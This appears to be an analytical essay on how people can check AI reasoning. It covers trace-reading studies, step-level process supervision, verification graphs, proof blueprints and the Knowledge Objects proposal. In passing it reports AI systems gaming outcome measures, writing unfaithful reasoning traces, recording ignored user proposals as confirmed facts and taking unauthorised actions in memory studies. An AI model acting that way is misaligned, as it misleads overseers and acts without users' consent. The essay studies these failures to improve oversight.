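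The damage was modest. Accuracy rose in every group once people knew about personality fit, by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of this difference may arise because the reasoning had slightly improved people's decisions when they and the AI had the same information, so those who saw it started from a higher accuracy. The task was also artificial, and people received no feedback that could have taught them when to overrule the AI. An experienced manager might be more confident in what she knew, but Chen, Gao and Liang point out that she might also be more impressed by reasoning in the language of her own profession.

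Alice is in a similar position with (c). She knows, as the assistant does not, that the only colleague who understands shared connection services is about to leave. She could read every step of the assistant's trace without finding a mistake. To use what she knows, she has to ask what the trace leaves out, and a well-organised argument may make her less likely to ask.

Seeing an AI's reasoning seems to increase people's trust in it without improving their judgement. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten questions in the style of a law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered exactly five correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers averaged 6.18 correct, those who also saw a summary of its reasoning averaged 6.11, and those who saw a full trace averaged 5.46. Both groups that saw reasoning reported more trust in the AI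 than the group that didn't. All three groups did better than the AI alone, so they must have caught some of its errors, but they overestimated their scores at about eight.

The lower score with full traces is hard to interpret because the traces came from a smaller model (GPT-5 provides only summaries) and people in that group had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, since both came from GPT-5. Showing summaries raised trust but had no measurable effect on how many questions people got right.

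### Tools that flag doubtful steps

If people find long traces tiring and short ones persuasive, software could point them to the steps most likely to be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool built to do this. It splits a trace into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim. A language model then identifies which earlier sentences each claim depends on. The software searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For logical steps, it translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas and uses a solver, a program that checks whether formulas are consistent, to test whether the conclusion follows. The user sees a diagram that marks doubtful steps in red and connects them to the later steps that depend on them.

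The developers tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, in which people had marked the errors. It found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were correct. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong found fewer errors (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%). In a trace with 100 checkable steps, ten of them wrong, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 steps at these rates. Eight of those would be real errors, and it would miss the other two. A person checking the trace would have far less to read, but would still have to recognise the eight errors among the 26 flagged steps, and might trust the unflagged steps too much.

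One of the test users, a mathematics student, used the diagram to trace a wrong answer back through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. Another noticed that the model, in a trace about baseball, had given a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without finding new evidence. A tired reader could easily miss either mistake. The 16 users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. But the developers did not measure whether people found more errors with it than without it, and participants in Lim and colleagues' study had also liked formats that led them to see errors that weren't there.

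For (c), ReasonDiag would probably flag almost everything. It marks a factual claim as an error if its search finds no sources or finds sources that conflict, and a logical step as an error if it depends on an unstated assumption. Its developers chose these strict rules so it would miss few errors, and they expect people to dismiss the false alarms. The claim that a shared service suits Alice's team has no source and depends on many unstated assumptions, so the tool would flag it whether the advice was good or bad.

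## How would people approve reasoning step by step?

People could split an AI's argument into separate claims and approve these one at a time, instead of reading the whole argument and then deciding whether they believe it, as most checkers do. Someone first lists the claims and records which other claims each one depends on. For each claim, a checker assumes that the claims it depends on are true and judges only whether it follows from them. If anyone later doubts a claim, every claim that depends on it, directly or indirectly, loses its approval until someone rechecks it.

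Statement (b), that six copies of Alice's program may need more connections than her database accepts, splits into seven claims:

| | Claim | Rests on | How Alice can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library allows each copy ten connections by default | – | Open the documentation |
| 2 | Nobody on the team has changed the default | – | Open the settings file |
| 3 | The team runs six copies | – | Count them |
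| 4 | At busy times, every copy may use all its connections | – | Run a load test |
| 5 | The copies may open sixty connections at once | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Multiply six by ten |
| 6 | The database accepts fifty connections | – | Open the database's settings |
| 7 | The copies may need more connections than the database accepts | 5, 6 | Compare sixty with fifty |

The assistant's answer didn't mention claims 2 and 4. Alice has to add them because claim 5 doesn't follow without them, and she might easily have overlooked them when reading the original sentence.

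Suppose a colleague remembers upgrading the library to a version that allows twenty connections. Claim 1 is then wrong, so Alice must also withdraw her approval of claims 5 and 7, but she can keep her approval of the other four. When she repeats the multiplication she gets 120, and claim 7 still holds. If the new version had allowed eight connections, the total would have been 48 and claim 7 would have been false. A doubt about a premise is therefore a reason to recheck the conclusion, but not always to reject it.

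For an argument as short as (b), the table takes more work than it saves. The method is meant for arguments too long for anyone to hold in mind at once, because several people can each check the part they know about.

### Training models on approved steps

AI researchers have mostly used this idea to train models rather than to approve particular answers. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, distinguishes between systems that developers train by evaluating their results and systems whose individual steps developers understand and supervise. The James Webb Space Telescope resembles the second kind, because engineers expected it to work based on their understanding of its parts and the plan for deploying it, rather than on having watched similar telescopes succeed.

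Ought gave two reasons for supervising the steps rather than the results. For questions such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, results come too late to learn from. A model trained on results may also learn to make the measurements look good without doing what people want. The main difficulty with supervising steps is breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. Ought also expected strong pressure to train the whole system on one measure instead, because this almost always improves that measure, even as the system's parts stop having a clear meaning.

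*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested step-by-step supervision at OpenAI. People labelled each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative step. The labellers knew the right final answer but saw no worked solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions looked convincing but had the wrong answer.

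The researchers then trained a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. When they generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, 78% of the chosen answers were right. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, this method got 73% right. A model trained only on whether final answers were correct got 64%, and majority voting got 61%. The two trained models had learned from different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions and the large process reward model supplied the step labels instead of people.

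As with training on preferences, though, nobody had approved the steps of the particular answers that the model chose.

### What replaced the human labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers soon looked for substitutes. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a method that needs only the right final answer. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. The software can find the first mistake among 64 steps in about six rounds by testing the middle of the solution, then the middle of the half that contains the mistake, and so on. But a wrong step may pass, because a model can recover from a mistake and still reach the right answer.

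In early 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compared human labels with labels from repeated attempts and labels from a model acting as judge. Human labels still gave the best results for finding mistakes, although there were fewer of them. They gave the worst results for picking the best of eight answers, where repeated attempts did best. The first result matters more to someone who wants to know where an argument fails.

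Since then, models have taken over most of the labelling. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) had a model analyse each proof several times and report any problems, then used a vote among further runs to decide whether each reported problem was real. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. *ScalePRM* (2025) combines many attempts by a model to check each step, without human labels or known answers. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labelled the steps. The researchers checked a sample of 50 solutions and agreed with 84% of the model's labels.

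In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a step checker without step labels. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only the prediction about the final answer. The researchers expected the model to get better at judging steps anyway, because finding a wrong step helps it predict that the final answer is wrong.

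They tested it on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions that a checker accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first mistake, so a checker can't do well by accepting everything. Training on about 3,200 solutions raised the model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. A model trained on the human labels from 2023 scored 56.5, but it was built on an older base model, so the difference is not all due to the labels.

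The method worked much less well for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. After training, the same model located 49.1% of first errors in agents' work, up from 43.7%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail by omitting a necessary action, which leaves no clearly wrong step in the record. One of the weaker models they trained on mathematics also became better at predicting which answers were wrong but worse at finding the mistakes behind them, the kind of outcome Ought had worried about.

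Researchers disagree about how far to rely on automatic checkers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than human ones, although keeping only the labels that several methods agree on makes them more reliable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a trained checker is another opaque model that can be gamed, and favours ordinary programs that check each step against a fixed rule. People now mostly provide the tests, such as ProcessBench, and audit samples of the labels.

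### Checking reasoning as a graph

A process reward model usually reads the whole solution at once. In *Graph of Verification* (2026), Fang, Zhang and colleagues instead gave a model one piece at a time. They treat an argument as a graph whose points are claims and whose arrows run from premises to conclusions. No arrow may lead back to its own starting point, because a claim can't support itself. The software puts the claims in an order in which premises always come before conclusions, and then applies one rule to each:

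a claim passes if (every claim it rests on has passed) and (it follows from the claims supplied with it)

The checking stops at the first failure. A language model does all of it, so the results don't show how well people would do.

The researchers first tried this on additions. A program started with a row of numbers, added each pair of neighbours to make a shorter row, and repeated this until one number remained. Half of the calculations contained one wrong digit. The largest model checked the additions either all together or one at a time, and was scored on the same kind of scale as ProcessBench. With two starting numbers, which need only one addition, it scored about 99 either way. With eight, which need 28 additions, it scored 49.5 when it read them all together and 98.1 when it saw each one alone. It had been told to check every addition in both cases, so splitting the task seems to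 have made it actually do so.

Ordinary prose is harder to split. An earlier method asked a model to pick out the exact premises of each step, but models sometimes pick the wrong ones. Fang and colleagues therefore checked whole paragraphs, with all the earlier paragraphs as context. On the Olympiad problems in ProcessBench, this raised one mid-sized model's score from 35.9 to 65.2. The model found the first mistake in 55% of the faulty solutions, up from 22%, but accepted only 80% of the correct ones, down from 90%. Four of the six models found more mistakes but also rejected more correct solutions.

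Using whole paragraphs has another drawback. If each paragraph may rest on everything before it, a doubt about the second paragraph affects all the later ones, including those that have nothing to do with it. ReasonDiag, the tool for finding mistakes in traces, tracks dependencies more precisely. It gives a step a green centre and a red outline if the step looks correct but rests on an earlier error. To find the links between steps, Chen and colleagues use a method that had identified about 90% of the premises in earlier tests. If the software misses a link, the tool can't use that link to flag a step that rests on an error. One test user also complained that when too many lines crossed, nobody could tell which steps were connected.

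### Blueprints

Software has to guess these links because authors rarely record them. Writing about scientific papers, Ma argues that an author usually has a structure of claims and evidence in mind and then turns it into prose, so every reader has to work the structure out again. Ma proposes that authors record the structure once, in a "blueprint" published beside the paper.

The model for step-by-step approval is a tool that mathematicians use to plan proofs in Lean. It shows a long proof as a graph of smaller statements and marks which ones Lean has checked. Terence Tao and his collaborators used it for the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and contributors could each work on one small part without knowing the whole proof.

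Ma's blueprints contain seven types of entry. Claims, evidence and assumptions make up the argument. Definitions fix the meaning of terms, and questions mark what remains open. A risk is an objection to a particular claim. A synthesis explains in prose how several premises together support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Typed links record whether one entry supports, expands, contradicts or addresses another, or is merely related to it.

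Each entry also has a status. A claim can be marked draft, stated or supported, and evidence can be marked missing, cited or verified. In a blueprint of (b), the documentation page and the database's settings would be evidence, and "every copy may use all its connections" would be an assumption. A colleague who doubted the assumption could attach a risk to the conclusion, noting that the copies are rarely all busy at once. Alice could answer with a load test, or change the conclusion from "supported" back to "stated" until she had run one.

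About a dozen automatic rules check for suspicious patterns, such as circular support, a "supported" claim with nothing supporting it, or one that rests on a claim nobody has backed up. The software only gives warnings, because it can't tell whether evidence supports a claim. A status is also only the author's opinion. "Supported" in a blueprint means that the author considers the matter settled, whereas "proved" in the Lean tool means that a program has checked the proof. The format has no separate fields for who approved an entry and the scope of that approval, and it would need both to hold endorsements. Liu and colleagues' Knowledge Objects are meant to record both.

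The prototype shows that the format is usable, since a person can edit a blueprint as a diagram in a web browser while an AI agent edits the same file through typed commands, and each sees the other's changes almost immediately. Ma has also made a blueprint of the paper that proposes blueprints. But nobody has yet shown that blueprints make checking faster or help people find more errors. Ma calls the expected saving a hypothesis and suggests timing the work on small projects and comparing how many errors reviewers find in papers and in the corresponding blueprints. The experiment by He and colleagues gives reason for caution, because people who had to judge each step first did no better overall than people who saw only the AI's verdict.

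Ma also concedes that authors can split an argument badly and hide the hardest part in one large entry, and that a dishonest author can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Journals might demand more work from authors without saving reviewers any time. Interpretive and ethnographic research may not fit the format at all.

### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate matters in a long argument. Suppose that an argument has 20 steps and that each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

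1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Now suppose that a checker finds 80% of the errors and the author corrects them without introducing new ones. The chance that a step is still wrong falls to 0.4%, and the chance that the argument contains an error falls to

1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 8%

Length can cancel this benefit. At the same rates, a checked argument of 100 steps has a 33% chance of containing an error, the same as an unchecked argument of 20 steps. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on traces with 28 to 154 checkable sentences. Not every error changes the conclusion, though. Alice's conclusion still held when the number of connections changed from ten to twenty.

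The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but one misunderstanding often affects several steps. If every faulty argument contained four errors, a 2% error rate per step would make only 10% of arguments faulty, not 33%. Dependence between errors can't make the 8% figure much worse, because the chance of at least one remaining error is at most 20 × 0.4% = 8%.

Whether checkers miss errors independently matters more when a second person checks the argument. If she also finds 80% of the errors, including 80% of those the first checker missed, the chance of a remaining error falls from 8% to below 2%. If she misses the same errors as the first checker, it stays at 8%. For example, two engineers who both remember the old default of ten would approve the same wrong number.

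The 80% may also be too optimistic. Checkers could find most arithmetic errors but few errors that come from a belief they share with the AI. If they found only 20% of the errors in a particular argument, the chance of a remaining error would still be about 28%.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, about 64% of flawless 20-step arguments will draw at least one objection. This may partly explain why most of Fang and colleagues' models rejected more correct solutions when checking them in pieces. People who use this method therefore need a way to settle objections, or they will reject most of the long arguments they check.

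### What local approval misses

These calculations cover errors in the steps, but an argument can also fail when every step is acceptable. Ought (2020) found this in an early experiment with film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Other people then judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument, and the argument passed only if all its steps did.

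The judges disagreed widely, so the results depended on how the researchers combined their answers. With the most favourable rule, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, arguments averaging about four steps passed for 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. With another rule, nine arguments for false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that an important piece of evidence was missing. For example, one argument concluded that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. It rested on the claims that he stressed the film's politics and that he was excited it was spreading. In fact, he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The quotation format also made this gap hard to point out, because no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

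Someone can also split the problem in the wrong way. Alice's seven claims are about her six copies, but another team's nightly report may use the same database. She could approve every claim, and the database could still run out of connections at midnight. Counting copies might also be the wrong approach altogether, if the real trouble is a few slow queries that hold connections open for minutes.

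Approving each step also can't reveal an alternative that nobody considered. The assistant's recommendation (c) compares a shared service with adjusting the limit in every program, but Alice could also raise the database's own limit from fifty to a hundred and twenty. Every step in favour of the shared service might be true, and none would include this option. Ma's blueprints have a place to record a question about other options, but someone has to think of it first.

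A series of good steps may not lead to a solution. In the first phase of their work, Lightman and colleagues let labellers guide solutions one step at a time. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress, and the researchers switched to labelling complete solutions.

The hardest part of (c) is weighing the considerations together. Ought describes a paragraph in which Ebert recounts a series of small humiliations suffered by a film's heroine. The paragraph as a whole shows that he likes the film, though no single sentence does. Similarly, Alice might approve the claims that a shared service is easier to monitor, that it keeps the settings in one place, and that its failure would stop every program at once. But the step from these claims to "it suits the team better" still contains the whole judgement. In a blueprint, that step would be a synthesis.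 Ma treats heavy use of synthesis as a sign that the author should have split the argument further, but here there may be nothing further to split. Approving the smaller claims would still help, because Alice could then ask an experienced colleague about that one step instead of the whole recommendation.

She can also turn some of the gaps into claims that someone has to approve. If she adds "no other program uses this database" to (b), the database's list of connections will help the approver check it. She could also add "these are the only designs worth considering" to (c). Nobody can check that from the other claims in the graph, so the approver has to know what else the team could have built.

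## What are Knowledge Objects, and would they work?

Suppose a colleague who knows the alternatives approves the shared service for Alice's team. Unless someone records the judgement elsewhere, it stays in a chat history, and the next engineer with a similar question has to start again. Liu and colleagues propose Knowledge Objects so that such work can accumulate. An AI system would draft short records of what it and its users had worked out, experts would check the drafts, and people and AI models would consult the approved records.

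### The record and its properties

A Knowledge Object has four parts. The proposal's example is about the singleton pattern, in which a whole program shares one object. In this case, the object manages the program's database connections.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim or procedure | A singleton for database connections causes errors between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) above 100 requests a second |
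| Evidence or reasoning | Reports on 12 incidents in live systems, and load tests |
| Scope and limits | Java programs that use the Spring framework and pools of connections; not validated for batch jobs or programs with a single thread |
| Validation | Alice, 15 January 2024, high confidence for the servers behind web services |

The record also needs five properties:

- Understandable: experts in the field can read the claim, the evidence and the scope.
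- Verifiable: the record has a place for who validated the claim, when, under what conditions and with how much confidence.
- Traceable: it shows where the claim came from, what supports it and how people have changed it.
- Controllable: people can correct, annotate or reject it.
- Reusable: once someone has validated it, others with similar questions can find it.

Liu and colleagues define the record by its properties because researchers have tried and failed for half a century to define implicit knowledge precisely. Anything an AI system stores can therefore count as a Knowledge Object if it has all five properties.

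When people and an AI system do ordinary work together, such as reviewing code or looking for a fault, the system drafts a record from what they did and said. Experts then validate the draft or flag problems with it. Validated records go into a published collection, and the system retrieves them when someone asks a related question.

In the example, an engineer called Bob asks whether to use a singleton for the connections in his own program. The assistant warns him about errors between threads, recommends a separate pool of connections for each service, and shows him Alice's record. Six weeks later, Bob runs into a deadlock (threads waiting for each other forever) involving a singleton and a pool of connections to read-only copies of a database. He adds to the record that the claim doesn't apply to read-only copies if the system allows only one writer. Liu and colleagues count Bob as a second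 endorser and his addition as a refinement of the claim's scope.

Bob's edit seems mistaken. Alice claims that singletons cause trouble between threads, and a deadlock is trouble between threads, so the incident looks like a thirteenth piece of evidence for her claim. But Bob has recorded it as an exception, and the next engineer with read-only copies may conclude that a singleton is safe there. The incident report might explain his choice, but the cycle doesn't require anyone to check his edit, so he can damage Alice's record as well as correct it. Liu and colleagues leave each organisation to decide who may validate what and how to settle disagreements.

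### Understandable and verifiable

Liu and colleagues distinguish "understandable" from "verifiable" because anyone can read a reasoning trace, but the trace may be unfaithful and doesn't show whether anybody has checked it. Experiments by He and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues support this distinction. People who saw an AI's reasoning trusted the AI more or agreed with it more often, but didn't make better decisions.

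However, Liu and colleagues define "verifiable" in two ways. When they contrast Knowledge Objects with traces, a claim is verifiable if a person can establish whether it holds and record that judgement. Their list of properties requires only that the judgement be recorded. A record can easily meet the second definition without meeting the first. Alice could enter "high confidence" after a week with the 12 incident reports or after a glance at their titles, and the entry would look the same. Bob would know from her name whom to ask, but not whether the claim is true.

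*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a very similar record, with content, conditions, origin and status, but is more careful about what it promises, calling it "a record format, not a guarantee". Its status field also distinguishes what someone observed from what they inferred or suggested. In Alice's record, this would separate the 12 incidents from the conclusion that singletons caused them.

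An approval also means less when the record is long and the expert has checked only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much less. Suppose a record contains n statements, an expert checks b of them at random, and a faulty record has f wrong statements. The chance that a faulty record passes is

q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b statements from n. If half of all records are faulty to begin with, the probability that a record is sound after it passes is 1 ÷ (1 + q). With two wrong statements and five checks, this is 82% for a record of 10 statements and 53% for a record of 80, which is hardly better than before the check. To keep it at 80% for the longer record, the expert would have to check 40 statements. If Alice read only five of her 12 incident reports, and a faulty record would misdescribe two of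 them, her approval would raise the probability that the record was sound from 50% to 76%.

The calculation assumes that the expert never misjudges a statement she checks, so real approvals would be weaker evidence than calculated. The result is a reason to use short records with a single claim, as Liu and colleagues have in mind, and to add a note of what the expert actually read.

### Could existing tools do the same?

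A wiki page could be a Knowledge Object by Liu and colleagues' own definition. Once someone has written down Alice's claim, a wiki page can hold it, and with headings for evidence, limits and validators, the page could have all five properties. Liu and colleagues argue that Knowledge Objects differ from the wikis and databases companies already have, because those tools hold what people have chosen to document, while Knowledge Objects hold what an AI has learned and nobody has documented. That is a difference in content, and a wiki could hold both kinds. Most wikis lack software that drafts pages from everyday work and a rule that every page must show who has checked it. Both would be valuable, and a company could add them to its existing wiki.

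Agent memories and skill libraries are closer to the proposal, because AI systems already fill them automatically. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked so it can reuse them. Agent Workflow Memory does the same for sequences of steps. Liu and colleagues call such entries "proto-KOs" because they are reusable but usually have no stated scope or record of validation.

Agents can make mistakes when a stored skill doesn't specify when it applies. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a skill for verifying the contents of a list before working through it. Agents also applied it to the similar task of looking up a single record, and did worse because of the needless checks. Voyager would never remove such a skill or limit when it applies.

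AI assistants can also store claims that no one has validated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied assistants that propose a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In some test conversations the user accepted the proposal, and in others the user changed the subject. Two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept many of the ignored proposals in memory. Of those they kept, they recorded 86 to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

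Developers could fix this by adding validation to existing memories, though Liu and colleagues expect people to skip it there. The records in Hermes and OpenJarvis justify their worry about current designs. But Chen, Chen and colleagues repaired much of the damage with an add-on, without changing the model or its memory. The add-on keeps a ledger of who proposed what, whether the user accepted it and in which situations, and checks the ledger before the agent does anything consequential.

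The researchers scored agents on pairs of conversations. To get a pair right, an agent had to act on the proposal the user had accepted and ask first about the one the user had ignored. The add-on raised the score in all ten combinations of model and memory. With a memory system called LangMem, the score rose from 17% to 36% for one model and from 21% to 51% for the other. The rate of unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for the first model and from 44% to 8% for the second. Validation can evidently be an add-on if the software doesn't let anyone skip it, although it is much easier to establish whether a user agreed to a plan than whether an expert was right. Liu and colleagues seem to accept in practice that validation can be an add-on, because their proposed pilot would add the five properties to Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory or a similar system.

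### Who does the extra work?

Liu and colleagues expect critics to say that structured records would put off users, who do not want to fill in forms when they talk to an assistant. They answer that the software would select what to keep and draft the record in the background, and that an expert might only have to confirm a suggestion to validate it. Users already spend effort rejudging the same AI claims because nobody recorded the earlier judgements.

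This is a good answer for Bob, who only asks questions, but much less convincing for Alice. If she confirms the suggestion without reading the incident reports, her approval gives others little reason to trust it, and if she reads them, the software saves her only the writing. Liu and colleagues can't promise validation that both takes one click and is reliable enough for others to use. Whether her work would become a bottleneck depends on how often others reuse it, and whether an AI could do it for her depends on what an expert's approval adds.

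*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns an AI agent's finished work into a structured record, an editable diagram of its steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed work that contained errors, some due to the prompt and some to the agent. They understood the work better and found more errors with the diagram than without it, but mainly when they cross-checked several kinds of evidence. On a related follow-up task, they succeeded about as often and took about as long whether they adapted the diagram or the old prompt. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a modest reduction in effort, but it doesn't support the claim that structured records reduce total effort, at least when the same person checks the work and reuses it.

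### Where the knowledge comes from

Liu and colleagues give two accounts of what a Knowledge Object contains. In the first, it makes visible what an AI has learned from its training data but people never documented. In the second, it comes from the work that people and the AI do together, not from the model's implicit knowledge of that data or from external documents. They insist on the second account because people who took part in the work can judge the result from their own experience.

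The two accounts can be partly reconciled. If the assistant has learned to prefer shared services, that preference will show in its conversations with Alice, and a draft based on them may describe it. But the description would be the assistant's theory about its own behaviour, and it could be as unfaithful as any reasoning trace. An expert who approves "shared services suit small teams" has judged a claim about teams without finding out whether the assistant relies on that claim or on something it never wrote down. Liu and colleagues' sample labels add to the confusion, because one marks an unvalidated record as generated from patterns on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers.

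Records of work can contain knowledge that nobody has documented. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), software inferred decision rules from traces of experts' work at a company, applied them to cases with known answers, and revised them wherever they failed. Over eight rounds, it found three undocumented rules about how the company's internal systems behaved, which experts followed without being aware of them. This is much like the externalisation Liu and colleagues imagine, except that the software corrected its drafts against known answers. Experts asked to approve the rules instead might not have recognised them.

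The singleton example doesn't test the difficult part of the proposal, because its evidence is incident reports and load tests that Bob can open. Somebody still has to judge whether 12 incidents justify a general warning and work out where the threshold of 100 requests comes from, but anyone with the documents can examine that inference. The claim was already mostly explicit, as it would need to be if only explicit knowledge can be verified.

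A record of (c), the advice to use a shared connection service, would be harder to write, mainly because its scope is hard to choose. The evidence might be a load test of each design and a colleague's memory of one bad outage. If the record covers only Alice's team this year, the colleague may have good grounds to approve it, but hardly anyone else can use it. If it covers all small teams that run several copies of a program, many people can use it, but the colleague has seen few such teams and has little basis for approving it. When advice depends on local circumstances, widening the record's scope makes it more reusable but harder to verify.

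Experts could reduce this conflict by recording the considerations separately. For example, "If a shared service fails, every program that uses it loses its connections" holds for many teams, and a colleague can approve it with confidence. The record would not include how to weigh such considerations for a particular team, so each team would have to do that again.

### From an approved record to a new answer

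Even a correct record doesn't verify what a model does with it. In the singleton example, Alice approved a claim about a problem, but the assistant also gave Bob a remedy that isn't in the record, a separate pool of connections for each service. The advice may be excellent, but Bob sees it directly above a record with Alice's name on it and could easily assume she had approved both.

Models also overlook the status and scope of what they retrieve. In the study of accepted and ignored proposals, 71% of the errors made by an agent with the full conversation history occurred even though that history contained the information it needed. Chen and colleagues then gave models only the proposals, with or without a label showing whether the user had accepted them. The label raised the share of pairs that DeepSeek's model got right from 7% to 41%, and with step-by-step reasoning switched on it got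 73% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero even with the label. DeepSeek's model also had difficulty with limits on scope. Even with labels, it acted when a user's condition applied, and asked when it didn't, in only 42% of pairs. These are all small, cheap models, and the best current models may do much better.

Software can enforce some limits, so people don't have to rely on the model to respect them. In *Knowledge Cards*, Ferreira (2026) proposes records, signed by experts, that state when they stop applying. One card helps an agent decide whether vibration in a wind turbine means that a gearbox bearing is failing. If someone has greased the bearing in the previous 48 hours, the vibration is unreliable evidence, so the card blocks the diagnosis however strong the signal, and the agent has to consult a person. This works because the condition is precise and a maintenance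 log can show whether it holds. A program could check Bob's limitation about read-only copies in the same way, but it couldn't check whether another team resembles Alice's. Ferreira has built prototype cards but reports no experiment with them.

A correct record can help an AI agent a lot, but a wrong one can be worse than none. *StateWise* (2026) tested agents on 150 cases in which they depended on one stored record. They scored 80.7% on task completion with the correct record and 45.3% without it. When the researchers put an error in the record, the agents scored slightly lower than with no record, and they took more unsafe actions than with the correct one. An expert who approves a bad record may therefore do more harm than if she had deleted it.

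### The experiment that nobody has run

Liu and colleagues report no experiment. They call for pilots within one or two years, each in a single field. These would add the five properties to an existing system for extracting lessons from an agent's work, then test whether validated records lead to fewer errors in later tasks than unvalidated material does. After that they foresee shared standards and, in four years or more, public collections with review tiers like Wikipedia's. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a pilot or a direct reply to the paper.

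The closest experiment came a year before the proposal. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three agents, all based on GPT-4o mini, store their past work and use it as examples for new tasks. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows how often they succeeded under different rules for what to store.

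| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last rule simulates a human validator who never makes a mistake, so the results show roughly the most that approval could have achieved here. Approval helped a great deal with health records and very little with network attacks. An AI judge achieved most of the gain for health records, but in driving the agent did worse with the judge than with nothing stored. The stored entries were also examples of finished work, without the claims and limits that a Knowledge Object includes.

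More recently, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who writes an agent's instructions. It gave agents "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a type of task. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, skills that people had selected or written raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the three combinations where models also wrote their own skills, those skills lowered the success rate by 8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having none. Some of these skills contained errors stated with confidence, agents never found others, and writing them took effort away from the task.

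Liu and colleagues propose that experts approve AI drafts, but the experiment didn't test this. Its results look like strong evidence for human involvement, yet expert-approved drafts could perform close to either group. Other studies also found better results for AI-written skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that skills agents created for themselves helped, though less than human-written ones. *SkillAxe* (2026) found that one round of automatic revision, with no expert involved, closed 47 to 67% of the gap between AI-written and human-written skills.

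*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a small trial of the everyday version of the proposal. After its AI assistants made a mistake, a software team wrote a rule for them and shared it with everyone. In 11 recorded working sessions, no mistake covered by a rule happened again, and new colleagues had all the rules from their first day. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the mistakes might not have happened again even without the rules.

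A good pilot would need more than the two groups that Liu and colleagues mention. Validated records could lead to fewer errors because experts threw out bad drafts or rewrote mediocre ones, or because models and people pay more attention to anything labelled "validated". The researchers could send a random half of the drafts to experts, and show some approved records without the label. They would also need a group with automatically revised drafts, to avoid crediting experts with improvements that software could make.

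Another group should receive irrelevant records of the same length. *SkillCenter* (2026) included such a control and found that skills retrieved by keyword never did better than irrelevant ones. The one skill a task needed made a decisive difference, but only when the model lacked the knowledge it contained. A pilot on tasks the model can already do would therefore find no benefit. It would also help to log whether the agent used each record and whether using it helped or harmed the result, as *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) proposes for agent memory.

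The pilot would have to be fairly large. Suppose agents make errors in 20% of tasks with unvalidated records and 15% with validated ones. At the error rates used earlier to test the assistant's track record, each group needs

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.2 − 0.15)² ≈ 711 tasks

It would need more if many tasks relied on the same few records. The researchers should also count the experts' hours, since a drop of five percentage points may not be worth that time.

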